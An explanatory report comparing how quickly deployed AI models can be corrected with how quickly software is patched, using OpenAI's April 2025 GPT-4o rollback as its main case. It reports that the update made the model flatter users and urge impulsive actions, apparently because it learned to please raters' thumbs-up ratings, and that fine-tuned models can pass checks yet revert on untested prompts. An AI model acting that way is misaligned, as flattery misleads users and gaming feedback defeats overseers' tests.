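# How long it takes and what it costs to correct a deployed AI model, compared with patching software

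## What has to happen before a fault stops reaching users?

Correcting a deployed AI model means changing how it behaves after people have begun to use it. Developers have to do this because testing before release never catches every fault. A chatbot may turn out to flatter its users, or a coding assistant may keep reproducing a known bug, and the developer sometimes learns of the fault from the public. Software companies have faced the same problem for decades, and they usually solve it with a patch, a change to a program's code that removes the fault and goes out to everyone who runs the program. AI developers have several kinds of fix, ranging from quick and shallow to slow and expensive.

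### A program and a model as things to repair

Software follows instructions that people wrote, so when a result is wrong, an engineer can find the responsible line and change it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, contrasts this with a trained model, which developers grow more than they build. They choose the architecture, the data and the training method, and training produces billions of numbers, known as weights or parameters. Training spreads each of the model's habits over many of these numbers, so an engineer can't stop a chatbot from flattering people by changing a single line.

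*Hotfixing Large Language Models for Code* (Yang and Lo, 2024) gives a small example of the difference. An open-source crash-reporting program searched for a colon in a whole error trace instead of only the first line. Its maintainers fixed this by changing one variable name. CodeGen-350M, a small code-writing model whose training data predated the repair, still produced the old line. To remove the fault at its source, the model's developer would have to correct the training data and retrain the model, which Yang and Lo call the "complete" fix. They cite a training time of six weeks on eight graphics processors for PolyCoder, which has 2.7 billion parameters and is small by present standards. Anyone other than the developer may be unable to retrain a model at all, because the original data is often private.

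The contrast is only partial, because researchers can now pick out patterns inside a model that correspond to recognisable concepts, and can strengthen or weaken them. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million such patterns in one medium-sized commercial model, though he thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more. In one exercise, a team deliberately planted a fault in a model and several other teams identified it, some with the help of these techniques. This is a real advance in diagnosis, but it falls well short of editing out a fault on request. In 2025 Amodei was betting that a reliable diagnostic tool would arrive within five to ten years.

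### The layers of a deployed model

A product like ChatGPT has several parts, and its developer can change some of them far faster than others.

The bottom layer is the weights produced by pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Replacing them takes months. A model at this stage is usually called a base model, and *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced AI models, describes developing one as a "months-long process". That estimate is rough and dates from 2023, but pretraining is unsuited to urgent repairs.

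Post-training comes next, in shorter stages that shape how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after an update made GPT-4o flatter users and validate them excessively, describes the usual sequence. The developer first fine-tunes the base model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model generates responses to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI had released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year. Each combined many separate changes, so the time between updates is a poor guide to how quickly a single correction could be made. Narrow fine-tuning takes days rather than months, and the training itself can be much shorter.

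The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. It is ordinary text, so an engineer can rewrite it in minutes. A hotfix is a small, urgent and often temporary fix made outside the normal release schedule. Yang and Lo class a prompt change as an "online" hotfix because it takes effect without interrupting the service, whereas new weights are "offline" because the operator has to reload the model. Filters are separate classifiers that check a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Tightening a filter's threshold also takes minutes, but training a new filter takes longer.

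The serving software receives a request, assembles the prompt, runs the model and returns the answer. Engineers patch it as they would any other program. A fault in this software can look to users like the model misbehaving, which is one reason the first hours of an incident go into finding out which layer contains the fault.

Fixes that reach deeper into the system take longer. A developer can change the prompt and the filters almost at once, but this leaves the model's weights, and therefore whatever it learned, unchanged.

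### Six steps, and two ways of counting the time

Any correction, to a program or to a model, passes through the same six steps:

1. Detect the fault: somebody notices the wrong behaviour and the developer recognises it as a failure.
2. Diagnose it: engineers work out the cause and how far the problem extends.
3. Build the fix: they change the code, the prompt, the filter or the weights.
4. Check the fix: they test whether it works and whether it has broken anything else.
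5. Release it: the company approves the new version and begins to put it into service.
6. Reach every user: the new version replaces the old one wherever people still run it.

Software security has a similar scheme. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, also lists six phases, from discovery to deployment. The finder's report to the vendor is one phase and the public announcement is another, while building and testing a remedy share a single phase. It is better to separate building from testing when comparing software with models, because the time each step takes can differ greatly between the two.

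Diagnosis is less conclusive for a model than for ordinary software. Even after withdrawing the update, OpenAI could offer only an "early assessment" of what had caused the flattery. Several changes, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

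Checking a fix also works differently for a model. An engineer can often write a test that a repaired program either passes or fails, but a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers have to sample its responses. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) used 25 responses to every prompt to measure whether a fix had made a model less toxic. OpenAI's pre-release checks include automated test sets, hands-on trials by experts, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. The flattering update went through these checks and still reached the public, because no test specifically tracked flattery.

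The six durations add up to the total exposure, which runs from the moment the fault first reaches users to the moment it no longer does:

total exposure = detect + diagnose + build + check + release + reach

Known exposure is the part after the developer has recognised the failure, so it leaves out the first term:

known exposure = diagnose + build + check + release + reach

Engineers who run large online services already distinguish between detecting a fault and mitigating it. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* defines time to detect as the time from the start of the impact until an operator can see the incident. Taylor (2019), in *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles*, treats time to detect and time to mitigate as separate things to shorten. The distinction matters because a long total exposure can mean either that nobody knew about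 the fault or that somebody knew and the repair was slow.

Deciding when a developer "knew" takes some judgement. A few of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the new model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because the user trial had gone well, and concluded two days after completing the rollout that the behaviour was not acceptable. Known exposure starts with that conclusion if recognition means the developer accepts there is a failure, but it covers the update's whole public life if a tester's unease is enough. The later starting point is easier to establish from published accounts, but it also favours the company.

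Suppose a web shop charges some customers twice, and a hosted chatbot (one that runs on its developer's own machines) sometimes gives a wrong dose for a common medicine. The table uses made-up numbers to show how the sums work.

| Step | Web shop (invented) | Hosted chatbot (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 2 hours | 3 days |
| Diagnose | 1.5 hours | 2 days |
| Build the fix | 0.5 hours | 1 day |
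| Check it | 1 hour | 4 days |
| Release it | 0.5 hours | 0.5 days |
| Reach every user | 0.5 hours | 0.5 days |
| Total exposure | 6 hours | 11 days |
| Known exposure | 4 hours | 8 days |

In both columns, building the fix accounts for less than a tenth of the total, though it is what people usually have in mind when they ask how long a fix takes. Halving the time to fine-tune the chatbot would reduce its total exposure from 11 days to 10.5, while halving the time to check the result would save two days. Real incidents are less orderly than the table, since some steps overlap and a fix that fails its check goes back to the builders.

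### Containment and remediation

Users don't have to stay exposed for all of that time. A team can contain a fault, which means stopping or limiting the harm while the cause remains, before remediating it, which means removing the cause. NIST, the US standards agency, makes much the same division for cyberattacks in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The guidance defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding, and follows it with "eradication", which includes deleting malicious software and closing the holes that let the attacker in. It also suggests considering how long a measure is meant to last, with examples of an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours, a temporary one that must be removed within two weeks, and a permanent solution.

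Engineers normally contain a fault before they look for its cause. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells engineers in a major outage to resist the instinct to hunt for the root cause and first get the system working as well as it can under the circumstances. *Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) counts any action that reduces the impact of a breakage as a mitigation, including a hotfix. OpenAI followed this order with the flattering update. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to soften the behaviour, began rolling back to the earlier version on Monday, and was still investigating the cause when it published its account on Friday.

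Suppose the invented chatbot gives 20 wrong doses an hour. Over 11 days, it would give 5,280. If the developer adds a stopgap line to the system prompt six hours after recognising the problem, and this cuts the rate to two an hour, the total falls to 1,932, of which 1,440 date from the three days before the developer recognised the problem. Known exposure is still eight days, because some users keep getting wrong answers until the new version is in place. A stopgap ends exposure only if it blocks the fault completely, so exposure in days needs to be reported together with how often the fault still occurs.

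The developer of a hosted model can choose among the following routes, several of which come from the toolbox that O'Brien and colleagues set out:

- Restrict access, by blocking particular users, capping the number of requests or forbidding high-stakes uses.
- Withdraw a feature, such as web browsing or the ability to operate other programs.
- Rewrite the system prompt so that it steers the model away from the fault.
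- Add a filter, or tighten an existing one, to block the harmful requests or answers.
- Roll back, which returns users to an earlier version of the model.
- Fine-tune the model on examples of the right behaviour, either across all its weights or through LoRA, a cheaper method that trains only a small added set.
- Attach a learned prefix, a short run of trained numbers that Arif and colleagues place in front of the user's input to push a flawed model towards the behaviour of a safer one.
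- Retrain on corrected data, or wait for the next model.
- Shut the model down, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta with its science model Galactica after three days.

Access limits, prompts and filters are containment, because they leave the model's weights unchanged. Retraining is the clearest case of remediation, provided that the developer has understood and corrected the cause. Rollback removes the cause if the fault arrived with the latest update, but not if the earlier version has the same fault. Fine-tuning is harder to classify. O'Brien and colleagues list it among the ways to remove a dangerous capability, but add in a footnote that reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the most common methods, only steers the model away from using the capability without removing it. A model corrected this way can pass every check and still produce the old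 behaviour when given a prompt that nobody tested.

Nearly all of these routes work only if the developer controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models such as Llama-2, whose weights anyone can download and run, because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". The developer of such an open-weight model can still publish a better version, but the sixth step then depends on each person who holds a copy deciding to replace it.

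## How long does a software patch take?

Engineers can fix many online services within hours, because the company runs the program on its own machines and a repaired version reaches every user at once. But much software runs on phones, laptops and office servers, where a patch has no effect until somebody installs it, so repairs often take weeks.

### Recovering from a bad release

Software teams often break their own service by releasing a faulty change. For *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), DORA, a research programme at Google, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. It asked how long they generally take to restore service after a release degrades it and somebody has to intervene. It also asked about lead time, the time from when a developer commits a change to the team's stored code until users can reach it in production.

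| Time taken | Recovery after a failed release | Lead time from commit to production |
|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 21.3% | 9.4% |
| An hour to a day | 35.3% | 15% |
| A day to a week | 28% | 31.9% |
| A week to a month | 9.4% | 28.3% |
| One to six months | 4.9% | 13.2% |
| More than six months | 1% | 2% |

About a fifth of DORA's respondents recover within an hour, 56.5% recover within a day, and about 15% need more than a week. DORA prints a running total beside each band's share, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's newsletter article *What are the 2025 benchmarks for the key DORA metrics?* gives 56.5% as the share who need between a day and a week.

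Teams recover from a failure faster than they deliver an ordinary change, which reaches production within a day for only 24.4% of respondents. One likely reason is that a team can often reverse a bad release by restoring the previous version, without writing new code. DORA's question covers rollbacks, hotfixes and patches, so the recovery times mix containment with remediation. They also include the time to notice the fault, because they start when the service degrades.

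Releases fail often enough that many software teams get regular practice at urgent repairs. When DORA asked what share of changes degrade the service and need fixing, the median answer was 8% to 16%, and nearly two in five respondents put the share above 16%. Almost half said that more than 16% of their deployments over the previous six months were unplanned releases to fix a user-visible bug.

All these figures are respondents' own estimates of what usually happens, and a respondent may forget a failure that took a month to fix. The published bands also combine every kind of application, so they don't show a separate time for online services. RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025), a commentary by an industry analyst firm, argues that companies have always been wrong to treat DORA's results as benchmarks. DORA recommends comparing an application with its own past performance. The survey is good evidence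 that recovery times range from minutes to months, but weaker evidence for any exact percentage.

### Writing a security fix and shipping it

A team that has just released a bad change knows what it changed and still has a working old version. A security flaw may have been in the code for years, so engineers have to write a new fix. An AI developer whose model learned an unwanted behavior in training is closer to the second situation.

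Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used products for security flaws, reported 376 flaws to software companies between 2019 and 2021. Each company had 90 days to ship a fix before Project Zero published the details, or up to 104 if the company confirmed that a fix would be ready by then. When Project Zero's Ryan Schoen wrote his analysis of these flaws, the companies had fixed 351 of them. The average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days for those reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021. Over the whole period, the developers of Linux averaged 25 days, Google 44, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83.

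These figures are several years old, but they remain useful because Schoen could break some of them down. The 52 days run from Project Zero's report until the company ships a patched version, so they include diagnosing the flaw and building, checking and releasing the fix. For open-source browsers, anyone can see when a fix enters the public code, so Schoen could split the total into the time before that point and the time from then until release.

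| Browser | Flaws | Report to public fix | Public fix to release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 40 | 5.3 days | 24.6 days | 29.9 days |
| Firefox | 8 | 16.6 days | 21.1 days | 37.8 days |
| WebKit (the engine in Apple's Safari) | 27 | 11.6 days | 61.1 days | 72.7 days |
| All three | 75 | 8.8 days | 37.3 days | 46.1 days |

Engineers needed about nine days to understand a flaw and write the fix. Users then waited another five weeks for a version that contained it, so about four-fifths of the total time passed after the fix was written. Firefox's time is split more evenly between the two stages, partly because its developers hold security fixes back from the public code to shorten the period in which attackers can study them. In WebKit, by contrast, fixes were public for an average of two months before users received them.

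Part of this time is spent on testing and part on waiting for the next scheduled release, though the data don't separate the two. Schoen attributed Chrome's speed partly to its rapid release cycle, which had recently dropped from six weeks to four, and thought Microsoft's monthly update schedule helped to explain its slower times. A company can shorten the wait for a scheduled release by releasing more often, even if it doesn't get better at writing fixes.

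Schoen warned that the samples were small and that companies might handle Project Zero's reports faster than other reports, because the team is trusted and will publish the flaw if a company misses the team's deadline.

### Getting the fix installed

In 2021 Project Zero adopted its "90+30" rule. A company still has 90 days to fix a flaw, but if it meets the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, which gives users time to install the update.

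Four years later, Tim Willis, also of Project Zero, wrote that the time a fix takes to reach people's devices was still a significant problem. Part of the delay, known as the "patch gap", comes from users who put off an update. Willis drew attention to an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap", which arises when one company's product contains another's. If a chip maker repairs the driver for its graphics chip, for example, each phone maker has to build the repair into its own update before any phone owner can install it. Willis considers the flaw unfixed for the phone's owner until then.

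Project Zero began a trial in 2025 to put pressure on this chain. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the supplier, the product and the deadline, but no technical details. Phone makers and others further down the chain then know a fix should be coming and can ask for it.

The best recent figures on installation come from the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 13,000 organisations. Verizon, a telecoms company, looked at flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to have been used by attackers. Organisations have more reason to patch these flaws quickly than almost any others. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, the median time to patch one fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of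 the listed flaws, down from 38%.

Qualys, a security company, supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of repairs. Abbasi, in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, uses them to track individual instances of a flaw rather than whether an organisation has fixed every instance. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of instances were still open in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024. About 9% stayed open with no repair expected. Yet the median time from detecting an instance to closing it was only nine days. This is probably compatible with Verizon's 43 days, because the last few machines take far longer than the rest. A firm that patches 95 of 100 affected laptops in a week has closed most instances quickly but hasn't fully patched the flaw.

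Organisations seem to be patching as diligently as before. The nine-day median held steady, and Abbasi reports that they closed more instances than in any earlier year. But the total number of instances grew from 296 million to 527 million in a single year, and the typical organisation had 16 listed flaws to patch, up from 11. Some of the growth in Qualys's count may be because it monitored more machines. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can close the gap, but Qualys promotes a product category built on that idea, so this conclusion deserves less weight than his account of the problem.

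### Whether AI has made patching faster

Verizon's figures can't settle this because they cover November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has made flaws much easier to find, but it doesn't yet show that people repair them sooner.

Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports a count by Google's threat researchers showing that monthly public disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers used only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, so most late patches do no immediate harm. But attackers can move quickly when they want a flaw. After an AI research agent found one in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure,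 and five more groups followed within the week.

Fixes for software flaws can lag far behind their discovery, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected security researchers access to powerful models. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of them, the projects' maintainers received 1,596 reports, and 97 fixes entered the projects' code, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that findings had reached 37,966 by 2 November, of which 217 were listed as fixed in Anthropic's public register.

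That is about 0.6% of the findings, but the percentage makes maintainers look slower than they are because most of the findings aren't in the public register. A fairer measure is that maintainers had fixed about 4% of the roughly 5,100 confirmed flaws in the register that Anthropic had reported to them. The register may also miss recent fixes. Even so, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the analysis behind the article, found only 15 additional fixes since September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings.

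Human checking is a large part of the bottleneck. By October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Some of the work then falls on volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic, examined 34 and concluded that 19 of those weren't vulnerabilities. The non-profit Center for Internet Security argues in *Security Stagflation* that such backlogs have forced cURL and others to close their bug-reporting programmes.

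AI may eventually relieve this pressure as well. *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, an editorial in the Times Leader newspaper, cites a tool that Microsoft tested on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The tool took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw. But confirming a flaw is only part of diagnosis, and all the later steps remain.

Everyday software development shows a similar pattern. DORA found that people who use AI more report faster delivery but less stable releases. In a 2026 survey by the toolmaker JetBrains, summarised in Help Net Security's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026), teams that use AI said that the volume of generated changes slows their reviews. Entrepreneur's opinion piece *AI Is Accelerating Software Development* cites a finding by the analytics company Faros AI that, across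 about 22,000 developers, the chance that a merged change would cause an incident more than tripled over two years. Faros sells tools for measuring software development, and a correlation over time can't show that AI was responsible. Still, these sources all suggest that AI speeds up building a change more than it speeds up checking one.

### Which figures suit a comparison with a hosted model

A hosted model resembles an online service because its developer can replace it without waiting for users to install anything. For each software figure, the table lists the steps it covers, from detection to reaching every user, and the model repair it most resembles.

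| Figure | Steps it measures | Use for a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| 21.3% recover within an hour and 56.5% within a day (DORA) | All six, for faults that a release caused, though the fix may only contain them | Compare with a rollback or a new system prompt |
| 24.4% get a change into production within a day and 56.4% within a week (DORA) | Check and release | Compare with the time from a finished fine-tune to its launch |
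| 8.8 days from report to public fix in browsers (Schoen) | Diagnose and build | Compare with diagnosing a fault and fine-tuning it away |
| 37.3 days from public fix to release in browsers (Schoen) | Check and release | Compare with care, because browsers follow a release calendar |
| 52 days from report to release in 2021 (Schoen) | Diagnose, build, check and release | Compare with the whole job of correcting a model's weights |
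| 43 days to full patching (Verizon) | Reach every user | Don't compare; it suits open-weight models and customers on a pinned version |

Comparing hosted models with Verizon's 43 days would make them look unfairly quick, because almost all of that time goes on a step that hosted models' developers largely avoid. For an urgent fix, the better comparison is DORA's recovery time, since more than half of respondents recover within a day. For a deeper repair, the better comparison is Project Zero's 52 days, which measures the time until the new version ships.

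Project Zero's 52 days and Verizon's 43 can't be added to give a three-month repair time for installed software, because one figure is an average and the other a median, and they describe different flaws in different years. Companies that run online services may also be faster than any of these security figures imply. Google's researchers note that such companies often fix AI-found flaws on their own servers without entering them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so some of the quickest repairs are missing from the public record.

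## How fast can a model be rolled back, and whom does the rollback reach?

A rollback is often the quickest way to remove a fault introduced by an update, because the previous version already exists. When OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users in April 2025, moving ChatGPT's users back to the previous version took about a day. But a rollback can only undo what the update added, and it doesn't reach everyone who uses the developer's models.

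### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that the update was meant to make ChatGPT's default personality feel more intuitive. Instead, the model began to flatter people. OpenAI added in its longer account that the model had fuelled users' anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

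| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | What ChatGPT's users had |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout | A growing share had the new version |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout | The new version |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was not acceptable, and changed the system prompt late that night | The new version, with softer behaviour after the change |
| Monday 28 April | Began the rollback | A growing share had the earlier version |
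| Tuesday 29 April | Finished the rollback for free users, with paid users to follow | The earlier version, for free users at least |

Users were exposed for about five days, from Thursday to Tuesday. OpenAI knew of the problem for about two of those days, counting from its conclusion on Sunday. It published dates but few times of day, so either figure could be off by half a day.

Detection took about three of the five days. OpenAI then spent almost no time on diagnosis or on building a fix before it acted, since it only had to know that the behaviour had arrived with the update. Roughly a day passed between Sunday's conclusion and the start of the rollback, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, placed on Monday night in a post reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI's account doesn't explain this gap, though the new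 system prompt gave users some relief in the meantime. The rollback itself took around 24 hours.

### Why the tests missed the fault

The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI had tested them separately, but it suspects that the flattery came from their combination. Separate tests can't reveal such an effect, and a developer can't test every combination, because ten changes can combine in 1,013 ways, counting every group of two or more. The developer therefore depends on its tests of the finished model.

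Those tests generally looked good, but none of them tracked flattery. The user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had also just become a reward in training, so the trial was a poor check for flattery, because a model that had learned to please its raters would probably do well in it.

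OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. None of this work had become part of the pre-launch checks. Some expert testers worried more about the change in the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against a vague sense that something was off, and it launched the model because of the metrics. A poor result on its safety evaluations could have blocked the launch, but these evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users.

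OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over a behavioural problem even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also promised tests for flattery and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers. These checks should catch more faults, but they may also delay later updates, including fixes. A rollback avoids most of that delay because the developer has already tested the earlier version and the public has already used it.

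### Why a rollback takes hours

A software team can often reverse a bad release in under a minute, according to *Model Rollback Velocity*, a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co. OpenAI explains its 24-hour rollback only briefly, saying it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. The post gives several reasons why returning to an old model is slow, though it doesn't describe OpenAI's systems.

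The main limit on rollback speed is serving capacity. As users move to a new version, the operator shrinks the group of machines that runs the old one. To roll back, it has to load the old version onto enough machines to carry all the traffic again. If it sends everyone back before those machines are ready, it can overload them and cause a second outage.

Suppose a chatbot needs 100 machines to serve its users. After an update, its operator runs the new version on 100 machines and keeps ten more on the old one. In a rollback, it can move a tenth of its users to the old version at once, which frees ten machines. It then reloads those ten with the old version and moves the next tenth. If each round of reloading and checking takes two hours, the nine remaining rounds take 18 hours. An operator that had kept 50 machines on the old version could move half its users at once and the rest two hours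 later, but it would have to pay for 40 more machines that sit nearly idle until a rollback.

Rebuilding saved results adds to the delay. Many requests begin with the same long instructions, so operators save the results of processing them and reuse those results at a fraction of the cost. The saved results work with only one version of a model. If the operator has discarded much of what it saved for the old version, as it may have by the time of a rollback, answers are slower and more expensive until it rebuilds those results. Operators also release new versions in stages, with customers at different stages, and have to reverse each stage without disturbing the others.

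The post says a typical model rollback takes seven hours and a well-prepared team could do it in 15 minutes. It gives no data for either number, so both are best read as an engineer's illustration. Its claim that rollback speed depends on capacity bought in advance is more convincing, because it follows from how operators allocate their machines.

By DORA's measure, OpenAI took about five days to recover from the GPT-4o update, whereas more than half of the software professionals in DORA's survey said they usually recover within a day. Recovery still took more than three days if it is counted as complete at Sunday night's prompt change. If OpenAI had immediately recognised the flattery and started the rollback, it would have recovered in about a day, close to what most respondents reported.

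Most of the difference in recovery time here came from how long it took to notice the fault and decide to act. Flattery is harder to notice than a crash, which sets off an alarm, because a company that measures how much people like its answers can mistake flattery for success. This is one incident, so it can't establish how quickly AI developers usually recover.

### What a rollback needs

A rollback works only if an earlier version exists, lacks the fault, can still be deployed and is good enough to go back to.

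Developers can usually keep an earlier version of a model, and Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly. But users can't use a stored model until the developer loads its weights onto machines, and Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. A developer can therefore restore last week's version more easily than one it retired a year ago. Withdrawn models do sometimes return. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT after releasing GPT-5, according to OpenAI (2026).

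A rollback also removes whatever the update improved. Altman said the flattering version of GPT-4o had "some very good parts", and OpenAI gave those up along with the flattery. That loss was tolerable because the update mostly concerned personality. The choice would be harder if the update had also fixed a security flaw or stopped the model from giving dangerous advice, since rolling it back would expose users to the old problem again.

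The earlier GPT-4o may have had the same fault. Fortune reported that Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", but OpenAI described rolling back only the latest one. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. An update released in April can't easily explain those emails, though they don't prove that the earlier version flattered people.

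OpenAI treated the rollback as a partial fix. Afterwards it was still testing new fixes, and it planned to change its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery. Outside checks were limited. After the rollback, CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought the reporter was a god, and it replied that no evidence supports any human being literally a deity. The answer was sensible, but one reply is weak evidence of how often a model flatters people.

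Suppose the developer of the invented chatbot that gives 20 wrong doses an hour rolls it back six hours after recognising the problem, but the older version has a milder form of the same fault and gives five wrong doses an hour. Over the same 11 days, users receive 2,490 wrong doses instead of 5,280. The rollback more than halves the number of wrong doses, but known exposure still lasts eight days. The stopgap prompt in the earlier example reduced the total further, to 1,932.

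Some faults are just as common in every version, so a rollback doesn't fix them. The outdated line of code that Yang and Lo studied is probably one, because any model whose training data predates the repair could have learned it, and an older version would have learned from even older code. The developer has to contain such a fault with a prompt or a filter instead, or change the weights.

### Chat users and customers on pinned versions

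When a rollback works, people who use a chatbot through its developer's website or app don't have to install anything, so they avoid the delay that slows software patches. The developer can still change the model for some users before others. OpenAI returned free users to the earlier GPT-4o before paying users. According to OpenAI's help pages, business customers also kept GPT-4o inside their custom chatbots for some weeks after it had left ChatGPT for other users.

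Many other people use a model through another company's product. A bank or a software company may send requests to the model through an API, a connection that lets one program call another, and build the answers into its own product. The company can choose a moving name, which the developer points at newer versions as they appear, or a pinned version, which stays the same. The tianpan.co post strongly recommends pinning, because if a company uses a moving name, its product may start behaving differently even though its own engineers changed nothing.

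Pinning, which means calling a version of a model that does not change, protected some customers from the flattering update. OpenAI said it had updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it also offered pinned versions of GPT-4o dated August and November 2024. A customer calling either of those would have kept the older behaviour throughout. But customers who pin a version also miss improvements. If the November version has a fault and OpenAI corrects it in a later one, a customer using the November version keeps the fault until it switches or OpenAI retires that version.

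A customer can sometimes switch models by changing a single line of code, but it also has to check its own product. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. So each customer has its own checking to do before the developer's correction can reach every user, and the developer doesn't control how soon any of them starts.

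Customers have to move off a model before its developer retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants and image models, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

| Model | Date of notice | Shutdown date | Days of notice |
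|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 (Anthropic) | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 version (OpenAI) | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |
| GPT-4o, August and November 2024 versions (OpenAI) | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |

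Anthropic's notice periods have become much shorter. In an older edition of its *Model Deprecations* policy, whose latest entry dates from September 2024, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice. OpenAI still promises six months, but it gave only three for the remaining versions of GPT-4o, without stating a reason. In the title of a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that this shutdown comes "without required notice".

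Shorter notice gives customers less time to test a replacement, but it also removes old faults sooner. A version can still stay in use for a long time before its developer gives notice. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o will be nearly two and a half years old when OpenAI shuts it down. A version near the end of its life is also unlikely to receive updates, since both companies use the label "legacy" for models that no longer get them.

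The developer can act before a model's scheduled retirement if a fault is serious enough. OpenAI exempts safety and compliance cases from its notice periods, though it promises in *Deprecations* to give as much notice as is reasonably possible. Anthropic's policy page lists no similar exception, but its contracts may contain one. Because requests to a pinned version still pass through the developer's servers, the developer can also filter out harmful requests or answers without changing the weights.

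A sudden shutdown can itself cause harm if a hospital or an energy company depends on the model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers agree with customers in advance on what restrictions the developer may impose in an emergency, and arrange a fallback for when the service stops. In one of their invented scenarios, criminals and political groups misuse a model, and its developer limits how many requests customers can send but exempts approved customers such as emergency services. Such exemptions keep essential services running, but would leave those services exposed if the fault were in the model's answers.

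Even a model's retirement date may not apply to everyone. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its general shutdown. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud offer Anthropic's models but set their own retirement schedules, so a version that Anthropic has retired on its own platforms may still be available on theirs.

When a developer retires a hosted model version by switching it off, every remaining customer loses access to it, including those who ignored the warnings. Most software companies have no measure this strong, because a patch leaves the old program running on any machine where nobody installs the patch.

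### Copies that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model cannot roll back copies that other people already hold. They can keep running those copies even if the developer takes the model off its download page. A company that offers the model to its own customers has to replace its copy before those customers see any change. The old version never expires, so total exposure has no upper limit.

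Some users want this permanence. A thread on OpenAI's community forum contains a request for the company to release the weights of its video model Sora 2 before shutting it down. Holders of an open-weight model can also repair it without waiting for the developer, for example by fine-tuning their copies. This helps those who know about the fault and want to remove it, but it doesn't stop a user who prefers the faulty version from keeping it, perhaps because it answers dangerous requests that a corrected one would refuse.

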